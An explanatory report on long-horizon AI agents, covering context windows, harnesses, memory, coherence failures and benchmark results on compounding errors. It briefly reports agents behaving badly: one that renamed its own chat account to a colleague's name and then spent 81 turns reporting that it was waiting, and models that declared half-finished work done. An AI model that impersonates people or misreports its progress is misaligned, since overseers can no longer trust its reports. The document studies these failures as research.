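# What makes an AI agent long-horizon: coherence over time, working memory and harnesses

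## How a language-model agent works and what it can hold in mind

A long-horizon agent is an AI system that pursues one goal through a long series of actions, such as rewriting a large program or reproducing a scientific calculation, without a person directing each step. It is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model can use only a limited amount of text at once and retains nothing after it has produced its answer. This makes long tasks especially difficult, because software outside the model has to bring back, at every step, whatever the next step depends on. Researchers and companies broadly agree on this, but they disagree about what "long" should mean and how much of an agent's success is due to the model.

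### The agent loop

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes a call to a model as a mathematical function, where p is the prompt (the text that goes in) and a is the answer:

f(p) → a

A language model keeps no record of earlier calls. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and using the model does not change them. A chatbot appears to recall what its user wrote a minute ago because the surrounding software sends the earlier conversation again with the new message.

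People call that surrounding software the harness, and in an agent it runs tools as well as resending messages. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the procedure in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The harness first assembles the context, the text that the model will receive in this call: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts such as the current folder, and the user's request. The model responds with a tool call, in this case a command that displays the README. The harness runs the command, appends the tool call and the file's contents to the context, and calls the model again with all of it. The model can then propose an edit, which the harness carries out and appends in the same way. The loop ends when the model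 produces a message for the user without another tool call.

If c is the context at step t, a the model's output and r the result of the action, one turn of the loop is:

a(t) = f(c(t))

c(t+1) = c(t) + a(t) + r(t)

The plus signs mean "followed by". Nothing in this simplest form of the procedure shortens the context, so the context is the same as the trace, the full record of the run.

Two features of commercial systems reduce repetition between calls, but neither gives the model anything to draw on beyond the text of the current context. OpenAI's interface has an option that lets a harness refer back to an earlier response instead of resending everything, though Bolin explains that Codex leaves it off and keeps each request self-contained. Providers also cache the computation they have already done on the unchanged beginning of a prompt, which makes the next call cheaper. Cached text still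 takes up room in the context, as Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* points out.

### How quickly the window fills

Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process in one call, including its own output. If an agent has a window of 200,000 tokens, its standing instructions and tool descriptions take up 20,000, and each step adds 1,500 for the action and its result, the window has room for (200,000 − 20,000) / 1,500 = 120 steps.

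| Steps completed | Tokens in the context | Input tokens over all calls so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,500 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 35,000 | 267,500 |
| 60 | 110,000 | 3,855,000 |
| 120 | 200,000 | 13,110,000 |

The right-hand column grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, because each call sends the whole history again. A million-token window would hold 653 such steps. But real steps vary greatly in size, and one 30,000-token log file would take up as much room as 20 ordinary steps.

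Measurements of working systems are similar to the example. Mason (2026), in *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, recorded 54,170 model calls from 857 sessions of real use and counted 4.45 billion input tokens, or about 82,000 per call. He classed 21.8% of these tokens as waste, mostly descriptions of tools the agent never used and old results the harness kept sending after the agent no longer needed them.

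Context windows in 2026 run from about 200,000 tokens to slightly over a million. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists MiniMax M2.7 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 200,000, Kimi K2.6 at 256,000 and GLM 5.2 at a million. For scale, it puts *War and Peace* at about 753,000 tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which a single answer may take up to 128,000. Most of Anthropic's current models have a million. Llama 4 Scout offered a larger window of ten million tokens, but it never caught on, according to Breunig (2026) in *The State of Context Engineering*.

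Some projects produce more than a million tokens of text. Anthropic reports that its Claude models worked on a C compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, across roughly 2,000 sessions. A session is the stretch of work between one empty context and the next. In a post that VentureBeat quotes, the company wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". The harness can replace older text with a summary before the context window fills, or have the agent keep notes in files and start it afresh from those. Either way, the agent's next step depends on what the summary or notes include.

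### Coherence and three ways of losing it

An agent can take a thousand steps and accomplish nothing if the steps do not fit together. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long-horizon agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call the missing quality coherence. An agent is coherent when its actions stay consistent with one developing picture of the goal, the plan and what it has already done. The picture has to develop because plans ought to change. For example, an agent that drops a database design after a failed test remains coherent if it then works from the new design, but not if it returns to the old one forty steps later for no reason.

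Since the model retains nothing between calls, the agent's picture of its task has to exist as text, either in the context or in external state, such as files and databases that later steps can read. This can fail in two ways. An earlier decision may be missing from the context when the agent needs it, in which case even a more capable model can at best guess at it. Or the decision may be in the context and the model may fail to use it, which becomes more likely as the context fills.

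Chen and colleagues name three symptoms. The most obvious is forgetting an earlier decision. For example, an agent decides at step 12 that the program will store all times in Greenwich time, but at step 90 it writes a function that stores local time. Each piece of code may work when tested alone, so the contradiction can go unnoticed until much later.

Agents also declare half-finished work done. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, which some call "context anxiety". Anthropic's interface gives this model a running count of its remaining tokens, so the model's input included how close the limit was.

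The remaining symptom is drift, in which the agent keeps working but no longer on its intended task. Breunig retells a case from Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which played a Pokémon game as a test of long work. The model was playing the 1996 original, in which the player gets past a guard by bringing him lemonade. It followed the rule from a 2004 remake, in which the guard takes tea instead, and spent many hours looking for some. Breunig calls this context poisoning: once a false statement is in the context, the model reads it again on every later call. Coherence is necessary for long work, but it wasn't enough here, because the agent forgot nothing and acted consistently on a false picture of the task.

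### Three properties that share a name

Chen and colleagues distinguish long context, long horizon and long-term memory, which discussions of long-horizon agents often conflate. Long context is a property of the model and refers to how many tokens it can attend to in one call. Long horizon, in their usage, is a property of the task and refers to how many sequential decisions or actions it requires, whoever carries them out. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system and refers to whether information remains available later, in storage or in the model's weights.

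A long context, a long task and long-term memory can each occur without the others. Someone who pastes *War and Peace* into a million-token window and asks who marries Natasha is using a very long context, but the task takes one call and the model retains none of the novel afterwards. An agent might repair a program in 300 small steps while its harness cuts the history down to a page after every few actions and deletes everything at the end. The task is long, but the context stays short and nothing is kept for next time. Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives an example of long-term memory alone. A user states a preference on Tuesday, Claude writes it down, and on Thursday the software inserts the note at the start of a new conversation. The information survives for two days, even if each conversation is only a question and an answer.

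The separation is a little less clean than Chen and colleagues suggest. Their definition of long-term memory covers information that lasts from one step to a later step as well as from one session to another, so the page of history in the repair example would itself count as long-term memory. The three are fully distinct only if long-term memory means what survives into later sessions, which is how this report uses the term from here on. They can also be logically independent and still depend on one another in practice. With a fixed window, a task whose trace outgrows it cannot continue unless the harness condenses the history or stores part of it elsewhere.

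### Comparisons with human and computer memory

Anthropic describes the context window as a "working memory" for the model, in contrast to the large body of text it trained the model on. The term comes from psychology. According to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, short-term memory keeps information for about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses it. George Miller estimated that it holds seven chunks, give or take two, and Nelson Cowan later revised this to about four. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch recast short-term memory as working memory to stress that people manipulate what they hold there, as when someone adds two numbers in their head.

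A context window is like human working memory in that it holds a limited amount of information for the present step, and everything else has to come from somewhere slower. But a context window holds hundreds of thousands of tokens word for word, and they do not fade after 20 seconds. It also lacks the control that Baddeley and Hitch included in working memory. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes the standard window as a passive, read-only buffer, whose contents the model can read but has no built-in way to select, refresh or rearrange. When an agent tidies its own context, it uses tools that the harness provides.

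People and language models also differ in what they can keep in mind without expressing it. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) asks the reader to imagine picking a number between one and ten and then answering whether it is greater than five. A person who can answer must have had the number in mind, but a model may say it has picked a number when no number exists anywhere. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) makes the same point about the word-guessing game. If the model claims to have chosen a secret word but has not written it down, it has no word to consult at the next turn. The exchange only narrows the range of words that would still fit, and the model in effect makes up the word as it goes.

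Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they could record a secret word there without the player seeing it. Unlike a person remembering a secret number, the model depends on its software to keep that reasoning available at the next turn. By default, Anthropic's interface keeps earlier reasoning in the context for its newer models and removes it for most older ones.

Engineers more often compare the window with a computer's main memory, an idea that goes back to *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023). Windows were small then, and GPT-4's held about 8,000 tokens at its release. Operating systems had long handled a similar shortage with virtual memory, which moves blocks of data between fast main memory and a large, slow disk so that a program seems to have more memory than the machine contains. MemGPT treated the context window as main memory and outside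 databases as the disk. When the context reached a certain share of the window, such as 70%, the harness inserted a warning, and the model could save important facts by calling a function. When the window was full, the harness replaced a batch of messages with a summary and kept the full messages in a database that the model could search.

Packer and colleagues tested GPT-4 with questions about details from five earlier conversations. It answered 32.1% correctly when working from a summary and 92.5% with MemGPT, which let it search the full record. The test shows that searching the original text works better than relying on a summary, but it gives little evidence that MemGPT overcomes the limits of a small context window. Each conversation had about a dozen messages, and by the paper's estimate GPT-4 could hold about 140, so the entire record would probably have fitted. MemGPT later became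 a software platform named Letta, as *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) notes, and its comparison of a model's context to computer memory still shapes how engineers talk about agent memory.

Mason thinks the comparison is structurally exact but places the window one level higher, as a cache, the small and very fast store beside a processor. He thinks the field keeps enlarging the cache while neglecting to build the rest of the memory system. But the comparison fails when needed information is missing. If an ordinary program needs a page that is not in main memory, the hardware detects this and the operating system fetches the page, without any special action by the program. No mechanism detects that a language model needs a fact outside its window. The model has to request the fact, which requires some sign that it exists. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls the resulting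 failure "memory blindness" and notes that it tends to be silent.

Mason's system partly remedies this by leaving a one-line marker when it removes a file from the context. The marker names the file and includes an instruction to read it again if necessary. Across 1.4 million simulated removals, the model requested the material in only 0.0254% of cases. That figure probably understates the need, because the material stayed in the context during simulated removals and the model had little reason to request it. Counts from live use would also miss cases where the model needed the material but continued without requesting it.

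### Long compared with what?

People use the term "long-horizon" for agents in four ways. Some call work long when its trace outgrows the context window, which is what the model can take into account in one call, so the agent has to continue without seeing everything it has done. Others call work long when it requires many steps that depend on the results of earlier ones, whether or not they fit in the window. The evaluation organisation METR measures length by how long a task would take a skilled person, and whether the agent can complete it with a given probability, usually 50%. Many engineers regard a long horizon as something a model and its harness achieve together, so the same model may be long-horizon in one harness and not in another.

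## Long horizon as work that outlasts the context window

The case for defining "long" by the context window is that the engineering problem changes when the agent's trace outgrows it. While the whole trace fits, the harness only has to append to it. The agent's earliest decision stays in the context word for word, and a model that overlooks it on one call can still use it on the next. Once the trace is too long, the harness can't send all of it, and what the agent still knows depends on a fixed rule, such as dropping the oldest text, or on a model that writes a summary.

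Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines a long-horizon task as one in which the agent has to stay coherent over a series of actions whose token count exceeds its context window. Its examples are large codebase migrations and extensive research projects, which take from tens of minutes to several hours.

Choosing what to keep is difficult because the harness must do it before anyone knows what later steps will need. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model summarises the history when the window is nearly full. The summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and the agent continues with it and the five files it opened most recently. If the agent rejected a charting library early on because of its licence and switched to another, the summary may mention only the library now in use. If that library fails two hundred steps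 later, the agent could return to the first one without knowing about the licence problem. Anthropic describes such choices as irreversible, since an agent can recover the removed messages only if the harness stored them.

Using the context window's limit as the threshold is also less arbitrary than choosing a round number of steps. *LongHorizonUI*, which tests agents that operate apps and games through their graphical interfaces, counts a task as long-horizon if it requires more than 15 steps. That rule is easy to apply, but the cutoff doesn't correspond to any particular change for the agent.

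### Three levels and how each one fails

Chen and colleagues sort research on long-horizon agents by whether the agent carries its history inside one context, across several contexts within one task, or across a series of tasks. *Towards Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a survey from the same month, treats the model and its harness as one system. It also has three nested levels, which SourcePulse's *Awesome-Long-Horizon-Agents* lists as H1, H2 and H3.

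When all the information fits in one context, the typical failure is that the model doesn't use it. Anthropic traces this partly to the design of language models, which relate every token to every other, so doubling the context quadruples the number of pairs. Models also train mostly on shorter sequences. *MemoryArena* (2026) measured the failure in group travel planning, where later arrangements depend on earlier ones. It graded constraints from one to five by their causal distance from the information they relied on. Agents with the complete history in context satisfied 48% of the constraints at the shortest distance and 15% at the longest. Missing information can't explain the decline, though constraints at the end of a long chain may also be harder to work out. *AgentLongBench* (2026) also found that accuracy fell sharply as episodes grew longer. At the same total context length, however,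 models did worse when the answer was buried in dense tool output, so the number of tokens is only part of the problem.

When one task runs across several contexts, the harness loses information each time it condenses the history. *AMA-Bench* (2026) found that many agent memory systems did worse than giving the model a long context, because errors from compressing and retrieving information accumulated over the task. Keeping the full history causes other problems. *Lost in the Maze* reports that web-search agents accumulate long, noisy pages until they reach the context limit, run out of tool calls or stop early. The paper's own system periodically summarises the trace, which keeps the context short enough for longer searches.

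An agent can build up experience across a series of tasks. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents distil records of single episodes into general facts and reusable skills. The typical failures are interference, in which irrelevant memories hinder the agent, and staleness, in which memories are out of date. For example, a note about how to run a project's tests may be wrong after someone replaces the build system. Chen and colleagues cite an evaluation in which reliability fell as irrelevant sessions accumulated around the relevant one, well before the memory store was full.

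This third level can exceed the window even when every single task fits. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) uses recorded agent runs with a median length of 103,886 tokens, about half of a 200,000-token window. It divides them into pieces with a median length of 7,261 tokens, each about 0.058% of all the recorded runs in its domain. That implies roughly 12 million tokens per domain, so an agent could fit any one run in its window but not all of them.

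Stored experience is useful mainly late in a chain of related tasks. *Leto* (2026) tested a memory system of the same name on chains of six purchases in which later choices depended on earlier ones. The system raised the agent's results by 1.3 percentage points at the first purchase and 7.3 points at the sixth, compared with having no memory. It was also the only system in the comparison whose memories helped more often than they harmed in all five test environments.

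If "long" means longer than the context window, only work at the two upper levels can qualify. Chen and colleagues instead measure length in steps.

### Outliving the context, the process and the supervisor

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) starts from the broader premise that a long-horizon agent outlives any context, any running process and any span of human attention. During a week-long investigation at a company, for example, the context fills up repeatedly, the computer running the agent restarts, the responsible manager checks in once a day, and some component the agent depends on fails. If the agent is to work with little supervision, the harness has to handle each of these limits.

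From this premise they derive seven bottlenecks.

| Bottleneck | Why it arises | What the harness provides |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | No context can hold the whole history | Short summaries arranged by time scale, from seconds to a week |
| State | Every process ends before the task does | Files from which a new process can resume |
| Autonomy | Nobody is there to prompt the next step | A clock that wakes the agent, and a file of the person's past decisions |
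| Resilience | Every component fails at some point | Monitors and restarts that require no judgement |
| Delegation | The work is too much for one process | Written assignments and reports between agents |
| Correctness | Nobody checks each step, and summaries remove the evidence of errors | Success and stopping rules fixed in advance, and independent reviews |
| Cost | Spending on the best model grows with the length of the work | Cheaper models first, with a stronger one after repeated failure |

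Cost limits how long an agent can run. A $3,000 budget buys 60 hours of a model that costs $50 an hour, so longer work on that budget has to run partly on cheaper models.

Nijkamp and colleagues tested the design by having an agent reproduce a published result in reinforcement learning, a method of training models by trial and reward. Over ten days, the main agent woke 211 times, went through 47 context resets and referred 25 matters to a person. It never read more than forty lines of any log or source file directly, and other agents summarised the rest. The harness did not let a session end until the agent had written to a file where the work stood. After a reset, the agent read that file, the plan and the person's earlier decisions. If the running journal was newer than the file, the agent relied on the journal instead.

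The agent reproduced the result. Nijkamp and colleagues call the campaign an existence proof, which is fair because they ran it once, without a comparison. It shows that work can continue through dozens of resets, but not that an agent needs all seven mechanisms.

Their premise also supports a broader definition, under which work is long-horizon if it outlasts whatever is carrying it out, such as a context window, a running process or a manager's workday. The context window is the limit specific to language models. An unlimited window would remove that horizon bottleneck, but processes would still crash and managers would still stop work for the day.

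### Measuring the trace against the window

The definition becomes exact with two quantities, in a notation that is this report's own. Let T be the length of the trace in tokens and W the size of the context window. The crude measure of how long a piece of work is for a particular agent is then:

T / W

Work is long-horizon in this sense when the ratio of its trace length, T, to the size of the context window exceeds 1. T counts each token once, even if the harness sends it to the model a hundred times. A job with a 600,000-token trace has a ratio of 3 with a 200,000-token window and 0.6 with a million-token window.

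The agent has to start from a condensed history slightly more often than the ratio implies. Suppose 20,000 of the 600,000 tokens are standing instructions, which every context has to include, and each handover summary takes 10,000 tokens. The first 200,000-token context then has room for 180,000 tokens of new work, and each later one has room for 170,000. The job's 580,000 tokens of new work therefore need four contexts and three handovers, instead of the three contexts and two handovers implied by a ratio of 3.

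A bigger weakness is that T/W treats all of the trace as equally worth remembering. If every step needs only what happened in the last few minutes, a harness can drop the oldest text for days without harm. What matters is the distance between the place in the trace where a fact appears and the place where the agent needs it:

d = (position where the agent needs the fact) − (position where the fact last appeared)

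If the harness simply drops the oldest text, a fact is still in the context when d is smaller than W minus the space taken up by standing instructions. Let D be the largest d in a job. The invented examples below show how much D/W can differ from T/W in a 200,000-token window.

| Job | T | D | T/W | D/W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate 5,000 unrelated product descriptions | 10,000,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 0.01 |
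| Rewrite a program, following design decisions made at the start | 600,000 | 550,000 | 3 | 2.75 |
| Check a contract against a definition on its first page | 250,000 | 240,000 | 1.25 | 1.2 |

The translation job has by far the longest trace but requires the agent to remember almost nothing. The agent needs to know which description comes next, and it can check a list that it updates after each one. The contract job is much shorter, but an agent that loses the first page from its context will make mistakes at the end.

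D indicates only whether any needed fact lies beyond the window. The number of such facts also matters, because a harness can copy one definition into the standing instructions, but four hundred design decisions need some system for storing and retrieving them. These distances become known only when a later step needs a fact, so the harness has to select what to keep before then.

### How far back agents actually reach

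Measurements of programming agents suggest that most of the information they need comes from recent turns, but a substantial minority is older. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) ran two agents, Mini-SWE-agent and Trae agent, on 100 real software problems. The median run lasted 31.5 turns for Mini-SWE-agent and 42.5 for Trae agent. With the full history available, Mini-SWE-agent typically edited a file one turn after last reading it, and Trae agent four turns after. When the agents reread the same content, the median gap was six turns for Mini-SWE-agent and twelve for Trae agent. A harness that kept only the last ten turns would have dropped the earlier copy in 34% of Mini-SWE-agent's rereadings and 56% of Trae agent's. These figures cover only files, and a design decision may well matter for longer than a file's text.

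Distance also matters less when the agent can look the fact up again. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted every tool result more than two turns old, and Mini-SWE-agent and Trae agent solved 69 and 70 of the 100 problems, against averages of 72.6 and 74.6 with everything kept. Neither drop was statistically significant. The agents reread what they had lost, which made the median run 19% longer for Mini-SWE-agent and 73% longer for Trae agent. Deleting only the agents' old reasoning did no measurable harm. But when the researchers deleted tool results, reasoning and the record of past commands together, the agents solved only 59 and 43 problems. Some of that loss may come from deleting more text. It also fits the idea that an agent can reread a file but needs some record of its earlier work to recover what it has tried and why.

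*TraceLite* (2026) found that 41.75% of the tool results in programming agents' traces overlapped with another result in the same trace, usually a recent one. Other results became useless partway through. Once an agent has found a fault and started repairing it, the agent no longer needs most of the files it searched. A high T/W can therefore come from a wasteful agent as well as from a demanding task.

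### What happens when windows grow

One objection is that a task stops being long-horizon whenever someone releases a model with a large enough window. The same 600,000-token job would be long for one model and short for another. The 103,886-token runs described above would have scored 13 in GPT-4's original window of about 8,000 tokens, but they score about 0.5 in a 200,000-token window and 0.1 in a million-token one.

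Under this definition, the same run can be long for an agent with an 8,000-token window but not for one with a million-token window. An agent with the smaller window could finish the run only if its harness repeatedly condensed or stored its history. A million-token window removes that part of the problem because the harness can append everything, and the definition is intended to reflect this change.

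Nijkamp and colleagues reply instead that the campaign will always be longer than the context. This is true of work without a natural end, such as running a company's servers, but a job of fixed size could fit in a larger window. Anthropic also argues against waiting for larger windows, because it expects irrelevant text to degrade performance in windows of any size for the foreseeable future. That is a good reason to manage the context carefully, but a weaker argument for defining long-horizon work as work that exceeds the window, because it implies that problems begin before the window is full.

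Defining long-horizon work relative to the context window makes comparisons harder. Saying that agents now handle "long-horizon tasks" means little without the window size, and a ratio from 2023 can't be compared with one from 2026 without the underlying token counts. T also depends on the agent as well as the task. The two programming agents used the same model on the same problems, yet one typically took about a third more turns than the other.

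### Cases the definition leaves undecided

It isn't settled whether W should be the advertised window or the part the model uses well. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) warns that an agent may use its context less effectively before it reaches the hard limit, and Anthropic describes agents exhausting their "effective context windows". If a model with a million-token window works reliably only up to 150,000 tokens, the 600,000-token job scores 4 instead of 0.6. But the size of the effective window varies with what the model has to find and how much similar text surrounds it.

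Dividing work among several agents raises a similar difficulty about T, because it is unclear whose tokens to count. Anthropic describes a lead agent that sends out helpers, each of which may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. If 40 helpers use 50,000 tokens each, the full trace is at least two million tokens. If their summaries average 1,500 tokens, the lead agent reads 60,000. With a 200,000-token window, the project is at least 10 times the size of the window if T includes every agent's tokens, but 0.3 times if T includes only the summaries the lead agent reads.

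An agent can also be responsible for something for much longer than any single run lasts. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a service within its operating limits for a quarter of a year but needs only a short run each week. If each run takes 20,000 tokens, one week fills 0.1 of a 200,000-token window, and all thirteen weeks together would fill 1.3 windows. The total is the better measure if the agent has to notice a slow trend across the weeks, while the weekly figure is better if each check is independent.

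Elapsed time may have little to do with the ratio. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* describes agents that make progress over many sessions, possibly for days or weeks. Such an agent might spend most of a day waiting for a simulation to finish and add only a few hundred tokens to its trace. *Towards Long-Horizon Agents* accordingly distinguishes long-running execution from long-horizon agency.

T/W also does not measure how closely the steps depend on one another. A puzzle might take an agent 400 moves and 40,000 tokens, a fifth of a 200,000-token window. Every move would stay in context, but a mistake on the third could still ruin the remaining 397.

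## Long horizon as a long chain of dependent actions

In the 400-move puzzle, each move starts from the position that the earlier moves produced. If "long" means having many dependent actions, as it does for Chen and colleagues, the puzzle is long for every agent, whatever the size of its context window.

Researchers can compare agents by a fixed property of the task, such as the number of actions it requires. Suppose an agent from 2023 completed half of the 20-action tasks in some collection, and an agent from 2026 completes half of the 200-action tasks. The second agent can sustain longer work, regardless of the size of either agent's context window. Researchers can also lengthen a task while changing as little else as possible, and see where success drops. The length of an agent's own run is unsuitable for these comparisons because it depends partly on how well the agent works.

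### Intrinsic horizon and compositional depth

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, quantify this idea with a task's intrinsic horizon, H*, which is the fewest effective actions an optimal agent would need to complete it. In their example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping site, H* is 8. The optimal agent starts by searching, filtering by price and sorting by rating, and its eighth action is the checkout. Another agent might open the wrong pages and take 30 actions, but H* would still be 8. Researchers can determine H* from an expert's demonstration, a program that computes the best solution or a formal specification of the task.

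By this definition, a simple task is still short even if an agent spends 50 actions on it because it keeps failing at one part. If the agent is failing because it can't operate a drop-down menu, for example, better memory or planning won't help.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a run. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run contained 98 actions, although the task required only a few. Wang, Wen and colleagues call the number of actions taken the realised horizon and the number needed the required horizon, and note that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations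 to eighty.

Two tasks with the same H* can differ in how many decisions they involve. Wang and colleagues therefore add compositional depth, s, the largest number of decision points on any path through the task. A plain sequence of actions has s = 1. By their count, a task of the form "if A holds, carry out plan B, otherwise plan C, then merge the results" has s = 3. In their experiments, however, s is the number of subtasks, which is a different measure. Three errands in a row, with no branches, would then have s = 3 instead of 1.

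### Lengthening tasks in four domains

Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens simple tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts necessary steps between the existing ones:

H*(extended) = H*(base) + Δ(s)

Here Δ(s) is the number of added actions, which grows with s. For example, if the base task is to make a log file writable, the longer version might require the agent to make the file read-only and verify the change before making it writable. Each extension typically adds one or two permission checks to an operating-system task, or two or three filters to a database query.

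Breadth extension joins several base tasks into one:

H*(joined) = H*(task 1) + … + H*(task s) + ε(s)

The last term covers coordination, such as checking that a robot didn't knock over a cylinder while stacking cubes. If three tasks need 5, 6 and 4 actions and combining them requires two checks, H* is 17. Only depth extension reliably lengthens the chain of dependent actions, since adding an independent errand can double the number of actions without lengthening the chain.

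Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on more than 700 tasks and collected 3,132 traces. The agents succeeded in 36.3% of them.

| Domain | Traces | Success rate | Where success collapsed | Planning errors as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 767 | 24.1% | After very few extensions | 74.9% |
| Operating system | 2,146 | 40.3% | At later levels | 36.7% |
| Databases | 84 | 36.9% | At later levels | 79.3% |
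| Simulated robot arms | 135 | 42.2% | From the first extensions | 94.9% |

Success generally held steady or declined slowly over the first extensions, then dropped sharply. It fell most steeply for the robot arms. GPT-5-mini completed 92.6% of the shortest tasks, then 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as the tasks grew longer, while Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 96.3% to 3.7%.

The robot tasks barely test coherence during a long run, because the agent wrote its whole plan in advance and the simulator then executed it. The agent couldn't see a dropped cube and pick it up again. In one failed plan, the arm moved to a second cube while still holding the first. For the website and operating-system tests, Wang and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had already solved. This ensured that the short versions were feasible, but some of those successes may have been lucky. Part of the later decline could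 then come from lucky successes that weren't repeated.

A language model sorted the 1,995 failures into seven categories, including planning errors, misread instructions and forgotten constraints. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but their published breakdown is by domain and model and doesn't show how the mix changes with length. The models failed in different ways at the same kind of work. On operating-system tasks, the GPT model's failures were mostly planning errors (57.7%) and memory limits (24.6%). Claude more often failed to cope with the state of the system (44.3%) or misread the instructions (23.4%).

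Wang and colleagues checked the automated judge by comparing its labels with a person's on 40 traces. The judge and the person agreed with a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Two human experts reached only 0.61 with each other, so the categories leave room for disagreement. Forty traces are also a small sample for checking labels on almost 2,000 failures, particularly in the rarer categories.

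### How errors compound

Suppose an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then:

P(success) = pⁿ

With 99% accuracy per step, an agent completes 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 50% chance of completing all 100 steps, it needs a per-step accuracy of p = 0.5^(1/100), or about 99.3%.

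| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

People often cite this arithmetic as a reason to doubt that agents can do long work. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used it to argue for optimism. The length H that an agent completes with probability s (here a success rate, not the compositional depth) is:

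H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small improvement on a test of single steps, but it multiplies the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing without an error by about ten. Each time the error rate halves, that number roughly doubles.

The formula also means that a low score on long tasks doesn't by itself show that length makes the work harder. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, give the example of an agent that has to make four independent repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when it attempts them separately. It should complete all four in 0.8⁴ = 41% of attempts. If it manages only 10%, something beyond ordinary compounding is going wrong. They call the gap the horizon residual:

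residual = ln(expected success / observed success) = ln(0.41 / 0.10) ≈ 1.41

A residual of zero means that performance on the short stages fully predicts performance on the whole. The robot-arm results probably have a large residual. If each level had added one subtask as easy as the first, compounding alone would have lowered GPT-5-mini's 92.6% to 86%, 79% and 74%, far above what Wang and colleagues observed. The additional drop could come from harder subtasks, interference between them or the lack of feedback, and the residual doesn't distinguish between these causes.

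### Recovery and correlated errors

Real agents can often correct a mistake before it ruins the task. When a test fails, for example, a programming agent can repair the code and run the test again. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, and the repairs themselves do no harm, its chance of success becomes:

P(success) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

An agent with 99% accuracy per step and no recovery completes 37% of 100-step tasks. It completes 61% if it repairs half of its errors and 90% if it repairs nine in ten. So it can become much better at long tasks without making fewer mistakes. Repairs lengthen the trace but don't change H*.

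Recovery requires the agent to act on signs of trouble. Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In the median run, the error that caused the failure occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. These figures don't show how often agents recover in general, because the sample excludes runs that succeeded after a repair.

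If errors are not independent, the success rate can be higher or lower than the simple formula predicts. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in one run out of ten and gets 10% of the steps in that run wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%. Because its errors fall in the same few runs, it completes 90% of 100-step tasks, rather than the 37% the formula predicts.

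Errors can also cause further errors. Peng and colleagues discuss ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same program. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a correct version of the code, but 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier changes. In one setting, 318 of the 663 failures after the first bug were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code, so almost half of these failures seem to come from what the agents had done earlier.

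### Models that see their own mistakes

An agent's earlier errors may affect its later actions through the context as well as the code. Sinha and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a task that required no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost every model got the first turn right, but within 15 turns, the chance that even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had made no errors fell below 50%.

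Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation grew. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. More errors in the history led to more errors at that turn. Larger models stayed more accurate after a long correct history, but even models with more than 200 billion parameters did worse when the history contained errors. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and attribute it to models learning in training to produce likely continuations of a text, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

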